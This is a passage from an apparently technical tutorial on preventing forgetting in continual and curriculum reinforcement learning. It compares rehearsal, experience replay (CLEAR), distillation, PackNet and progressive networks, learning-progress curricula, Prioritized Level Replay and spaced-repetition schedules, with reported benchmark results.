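Protecting old skills is worthwhile if the agent will need them again or if the target depends on them. Methods can preserve data from earlier environments, the agent's earlier behaviour, or its weights. Meinert and colleagues point out that replaying all past experience or keeping a separate model for every task only replaces the original problem with growing storage, model size or computation.

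Unlike engineers whose agents learn in a changing world, curriculum designers know when the environment changes and can usually run the old environments again. Many methods rely on knowing when the environment changes. For example, in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tell their agents when the task changes, because the results would otherwise depend on how well a separate method detected the change.

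### Keeping old environments in the mix

The simplest way to protect earlier skills is to keep playing some episodes in the old environments. In the last stage of the three-room curriculum, the agent could spend 80% of its moves in the locked-door room and 10% in each of the other two. All the data come from the current policy, so this works with PPO and needs no stored experience. The drawback is that the agent spends only 800,000 of the stage's million moves in the target room.

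In the two-weight model, giving task A any positive share of each update leads to the weights (1, −2), which solve both tasks, but a small share gets there slowly. With a share of one half, the slowest part of the error shrinks about three times as fast as with a tenth, and about thirty times as fast as with a hundredth. If no weights solve both tasks, the share also determines which task has the larger error.

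If the agent can make progress in every environment from the start, training on a mix of all of them also preserves its skills, without any stages. Rehearsal within a curriculum is more useful when an untrained agent would learn little from its steps in the hard environments.

### Replaying stored experience

An agent can also rehearse from stored data when an old environment is no longer available or is expensive to run. An ordinary replay buffer drops its oldest data first, which is probably why the SAC parking agent eventually forgot perpendicular parking. Reservoir sampling avoids this by giving each piece of experience a random number on arrival and keeping the pieces with the highest numbers, so the buffer always holds a uniform sample of everything so far. After two million parking moves, a buffer of one million would have held about 250,000 moves from each of the four angles, instead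 of 500,000 from each of the last two.

On-policy methods have to correct old data for the change in policy. Suppose the old policy went east from some square with probability 0.9 and the current one goes east with probability 0.3. East is three times too common in the old data, so each eastward move should count a third as much. If the old policy went north with probability 0.02 and the current one goes north with probability 0.6, each northward move should count 30 times as much, and a few rare moves could dominate the update.

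Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, handle this with a method called CLEAR, which weights each old move by

min(cap, π(a|s) / μ(a|s))

where π is the current policy and μ is the policy that made the move. The cap limits the noise but introduces some bias. CLEAR normally trains on equal parts of new and replayed data. On the replayed part, it also penalises the network for drifting from its old action probabilities and value estimates. This behavioural cloning keeps π close to μ, which in turn keeps the weights close to 1.

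Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR on three tasks in simulated 3D mazes, training on one at a time and cycling through them repeatedly. The scores are average rewards over the whole of training, so they reflect both learning speed and losses between visits:

| Training | Explore | Collect | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| All tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
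| One at a time, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR, replayed data only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

CLEAR recovered most of what sequential training had lost, and replay without cloning gave at least about four-fifths of that improvement. But mixed training scored higher on all three tasks, so CLEAR is mainly useful when mixing isn't possible. Training also cycled through the tasks repeatedly, which makes this an easier test than a curriculum that uses each environment only once.

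Across 900 million frames of experience, a buffer of 5 million frames did almost as well as one of 450 million, with slightly more forgetting. To test whether old data slow down new learning, Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at different points in the sequence. With CLEAR, the agent learned the task equally well whether it came early or late. With replayed data only, the agent did clearly worse when the task came later, because the new task made up less of the buffer. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR also did much better than EWC, even though only EWC was told when the game changed.

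In *Don't Forget the Critic*, Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) penalise changes to stored action values, because DQN has no separate policy to clone. They tested this on sequences that gradually got harder. In Flappy Bird, for example, the gap between the pipes narrowed at each of five stages, and the agent went through the whole sequence several times.

Stored values can be wrong. If the agent stores 0.3 for a move early in training and the true value is 0.9, the penalty keeps pulling the estimate back towards 0.3. Poole and colleagues therefore add samples throughout each stage and regularly refresh the stored values for the current task. They report faster learning, less forgetting and better transfer than with the unmodified penalty. But in a curriculum that runs only once, any errors left at the end of a stage would stay in the buffer.

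Replay can also improve performance on the current task. Shen and colleagues replayed a language model's earlier successful answers during GRPO training. This raised the final training reward in all six maths and coding settings they plotted, though it did not improve every measure in their wider results. However, *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) cites a survey that found replay can harm performance on new tasks (negative transfer) in some fragile domains.

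### Telling environments apart

Replay alone can't resolve a conflict if two environments look the same but need different actions. For example, if a robot arm's only inputs are the positions of its gripper, an object and a target, those inputs may not indicate whether it should push or pull.

Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, combined replay with a recurrent network that summarises the states, actions and rewards so far in the episode. The agent can use that summary to work out its current task without a label. They also capped replay at 80% of each update. Without a cap, an agent that weighted all tasks equally would use 90% of its computation on old tasks when learning the tenth.

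On a sequence of 20 simulated robot-arm tasks, the recurrent replay agent did as well as the same kind of agent trained on all the tasks at once. The other replay agents did much worse than their versions trained on all the tasks together. Separate networks for each task still did better than the recurrent agent.

In the first version of the paper, subtitled *In Praise of a Simple Baseline*, Caccia and colleagues gave more detail on a shorter sequence of ten tasks, of which the sequential agents learned only four. Three of those four came after the first task, and on these the recurrent agent learned faster than a fresh network, even though it spent most of its updates on old tasks. Replay with a recurrent network can therefore improve later learning as well as protect old skills, at least on tasks that the agent manages to learn. Methods that performed better also tended to have less conflict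 between gradients (a correlation of −0.75), which suggests but doesn't prove that reducing this conflict improves performance.

### Copying earlier behaviour

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Behavioural cloning and kickstarting both do this with a frozen copy of the earlier agent as the teacher. They also need states in which to compare the two networks, and extra computation to run the teacher.

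The teacher gives the student a target for every move, while the reward in the walled room comes only after twelve moves. But the student also copies the teacher's mistakes unless reward from the old environment corrects them.

As with the KL penalty in GRPO, closely matching a model's outputs on new data doesn't guarantee that old behaviour survives. In *HINT-WAM* (2026), a robot model trained without reinforcement learning fell from 96.6% to 37.5% success on four old sets of tasks after ordinary fine-tuning on a new set. With distillation from the model's own outputs during the new training, success was still only 44.1%. Adding replay of old experience brought it within 1.5 points of the original model, so distillation didn't remove the need for old data.

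*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines replay with distillation in a language model that learns from one specialised teacher after another. Without replay, the model's score on the reasoning benchmark MuSR fell by 11.2 points during the maths stage. It fell by 6.7 points when the model also trained on old material with its previous version as the teacher. At the end of the sequence, the average score over nine benchmarks was about 48 to 49 points with replay and 45.5 without it.

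The MuSR losses overstate the damage, however, because scores in this experiment mainly reflected whether the model wrote a line in the format the scoring program looks for. On two other reasoning benchmarks, the maths stage without replay brought the model close to the logic teacher's scores. Checking whether the answers are wrong before adding rehearsal could therefore save computation.

Distillation alone does little for the target task, and in robot-arm tests by Ahn and colleagues it left negative transfer as severe as before. They addressed this by using separate networks for learning and storage. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar division, but the network that learns the new task can start as a copy of the one that stores old knowledge if that looks like the best start. This could keep useful transfer that a full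 reset would lose.

### Reserving weights

EWC, and the related method that Luo and colleagues use for large models, discourage changes to important weights. A stricter approach is to forbid changes, most simply by saving a copy of the network at the end of each stage. This preserves every old skill exactly and has no effect on how the agent learns the target. It requires only storage, but something has to select which copy to use, and the old copies don't benefit from later learning.

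Progressive networks, which Rusu and others introduced in 2016, also let new tasks use old knowledge. Each task gets its own column of layers. The earlier columns are frozen, and each layer of the new column receives their activations as additional input. If a hidden layer in one column needs W weights, K columns need about

W · K(K + 1) / 2

for that layer, which is 6W for three stages and 55W for ten. According to *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, the practice of designing continual learners for forward transfer dates back to this method. But old features can also get in the way, as they did on the pushing task in Ahn and colleagues' tests.

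PackNet keeps the network the same size. After each task, it freezes the most important weights and frees the rest for later tasks. Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, in *COOM*, a 2023 benchmark based on the video game Doom, compared it with methods from the other families. All the agents used SAC and knew which task they were doing, both in training and in testing. These are averages over five task sequences, with 10 seeds for each:

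| Method | Average performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| ClonEx (behavioural cloning) | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 0.64 | −0.02 | −0.23 |
| EWC | 0.56 | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

The first four methods all prevented forgetting, but they differed greatly in how well the agent could then learn new tasks. EWC made new learning much slower than starting from scratch. PackNet and ClonEx interfered little with new learning, but neither gave more forward transfer than plain fine-tuning, so their advantage came from keeping performance on earlier tasks.

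The hardest sequence is an exception. PackNet scored 0.20 and plain fine-tuning 0.02, but fine-tuning had a forgetting score of only 0.10 because the agent had learned so little. Reducing forgetting can't help much when agents mostly fail to learn the tasks.

For the two shortest sequences, Tomilin and colleagues also tried keeping all past data. This method scored 0.89 on both, while PackNet scored 0.92 and 0.87, but it took nearly twice as long and used 16 times as much memory. PackNet's results depend partly on the sequences being short and the agent always being told which task it was on. PackNet also has to divide its weights among the tasks, which is easier in a planned curriculum than in an open-ended sequence.

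### Practising whatever is changing

An engineer who can still run every environment has to decide how often to return to each. Sampling them all equally protects old skills, but if only one task in a hundred is at the right difficulty for the agent, 99% of its practice is on tasks that are too easy or too hard.

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, studied this in Minecraft, where they asked an agent to obtain any of 107 items on request. Many items depend on others, so the agent needs wood and stone tools before it can mine iron, for example. Their method practises the tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing fastest:

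1. For each task, it keeps a running average of the success rate, p_fast, and a running average of p_fast itself, p_slow, which lags behind.
2. It transforms both averages with f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)), which magnifies changes at low success rates. A rise from 10% to 20% counts about eight times as much as a rise from 60% to 70%.
3. It measures learning progress as the difference between f(p_fast) and f(p_slow).
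4. It gives about 90% of the practice to roughly the fifth of the tasks with the most progress.

Progress can be a better guide than success rate for choosing which tasks an agent should practise. If an agent starts in the jungle 20% of the time and can collect jungle planks only there, its success rate stops at 20% once it has mastered the task. A method that favours intermediate success rates might keep assigning the task for no benefit.

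The one-sided version of the method counts only improvements, while the two-sided version uses the absolute difference, so it also counts declines. If an item's p_fast is 0.3 and its p_slow is 0.5, the agent is forgetting how to obtain it. The one-sided measure is then zero, but the two-sided measure is about 0.11, which can lead the agent to practice the item again.

The runs also tested a bonus for obtaining items other than the requested one. These are the numbers of items that the agent could obtain more than 5% of the time:

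| Training | Items |
|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 17 |
| Equal sampling, bonus for all items | 43 |
| Equal sampling, bonus only for items not yet learned | about 70 |
| One-sided learning progress, same bonus | 79 at its best |
| Two-sided learning progress, same bonus | 82 |

The one-sided version repeatedly lost and recovered a large share of its items. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain the cycle using saplings, which grow on the surface. When the agent gets better at collecting saplings, the method gives it more practice there. That practice improves its other surface skills, which leads to still more surface practice. The agent forgets how to obtain items underground, but the one-sided measure doesn't register this loss. The method returns to those items after about 1,000 to 2,000 updates, when it detects some improvement underground. Performance then recovers quickly, which indicates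 that much of the skill had survived in the network.

The two-sided version avoided these cycles with only occasional practice of old items. It also found every item that any other version found, including a few made from diamond, so protecting old skills did not prevent progress on the hardest tasks. The three-item difference between the two versions' best results means little, because each version had only one run, which took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, although Kanitscheider and colleagues say that differences between runs were small. The bonus accounted for about 53 of the 65 items gained over equal sampling.

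The method also fails to prioritize a skill that has disappeared so completely that both averages are near zero, because the two-sided measure is then near zero too. The agent can relearn such a skill only through the small amount of practice that goes to tasks without progress, or through practice on related tasks.

### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) developed a similar approach in *Prioritized Level Replay* for games that generate their own levels. The method stores a label for each level rather than the agent's old moves. The agent plays a chosen level again with its current policy, so PPO can use the resulting data.

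The method scores each level by the average size of the errors in the agent's value predictions the last time it played there. Large errors suggest that the agent still has something to learn. The probability of replaying a level is

(1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_stale

P_score favours levels with high scores. It is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where rank 1 is the highest score and a smaller β concentrates practice on the top levels. P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level.

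Suppose the locked-door room has the largest errors, the walled room comes second and the empty room third. The agent last played them 1, 4 and 15 episodes ago. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the probabilities of replaying them next are about 90%, 2% and 7.5%. By score alone, the agent would almost never return to the empty room. Jiang and colleagues included staleness to keep the scores up to date, but including it also guarantees some rehearsal.

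The tests compared the method with equal sampling on 16 games, using 200 training levels per game and 10 runs. The method significantly improved performance on new levels in 10 of the games. Combined with the leading method of the time, which altered the agent's input images, it raised test returns by 76% over standard training. Equal sampling is a form of mixed training, so a good schedule can do better than mixing evenly. However, the tests did not measure how well the agent retained old levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still describes the method using the same two factors, score and staleness.

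Value errors are an imperfect sign of forgetting. When an agent starts to fail on a familiar level, its value predictions are too high, so a score based on these errors rises. Once the agent has learned to expect failure, the errors shrink, and the level looks much like one that is too hard. Rutherford and colleagues found that such scores can also favour levels the agent has already mastered.

### Spaced repetition

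Speckmann and Eimer (2025), in *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents, like people, remember what they have learned for longer if they review it at increasing intervals. They trained a PPO agent to get around a wall in a grid world until it succeeded 80% of the time. They then trained it on an empty grid until its success rate on the first task fell to 10% or less, and repeated the cycle.

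In six of ten runs, the agent took longer to forget the first task as the cycles went on. In the other four, the rate of forgetting stayed about the same. The agent did not lose the ability to relearn in any run. Repetition therefore seems to help some agents without harming the rest, though ten runs on one pair of tasks can't show how common the benefit is.

Speckmann and Eimer built two methods that people use to schedule their studying into the Prioritized Level Replay framework. In the Leitner system, a task moves up through five stages each time the agent solves it, and returns to the first stage after a failure. SuperMemo also takes into account how well the agent did, and brings back poorly solved tasks sooner. They compared both systems with the original Prioritized Level Replay and random task selection on 15 grid-world tasks, using 10 seeds for each.

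Prioritized Level Replay had the highest average final score and the most consistent results, but the ranges of all four methods overlapped considerably. Random choice had an average close to the others but a much wider spread. The two study systems were meant to prevent forgetting, but their scores had fallen further from their best by the end of training.

No method was best on every task. SuperMemo did much better than Prioritized Level Replay on some, such as fetching a key and opening a door, while choosing tasks at random was best on others. Random choice is therefore a serious alternative to a more elaborate schedule when there are only a few tasks and the agent can already start to learn them.

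These results probably occur because practice on one task can preserve skill at another, though not always equally in both directions. Speckmann and Eimer alternated the empty grid with one of two related tasks, Unlock and DoorKey, and tested the agent on both of them. Practice on either task improved performance on the other, but practice on Unlock helped with DoorKey more than the reverse. In a second pair of tasks, practice at going to a door somewhat improved the agent's ability to go to an object, but there was no clear effect in the other direction.

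None of the four schedules accounts for such relationships. For example, practice on Unlock may preserve both skills, but a schedule that treats the tasks separately spends time on each. Measuring every relationship among 15 tasks would require 210 tests, since each task can affect 14 others. A typical curriculum has only three or four stages and would require 6 or 12 tests, so an engineer could run them all before deciding which old environments to keep.
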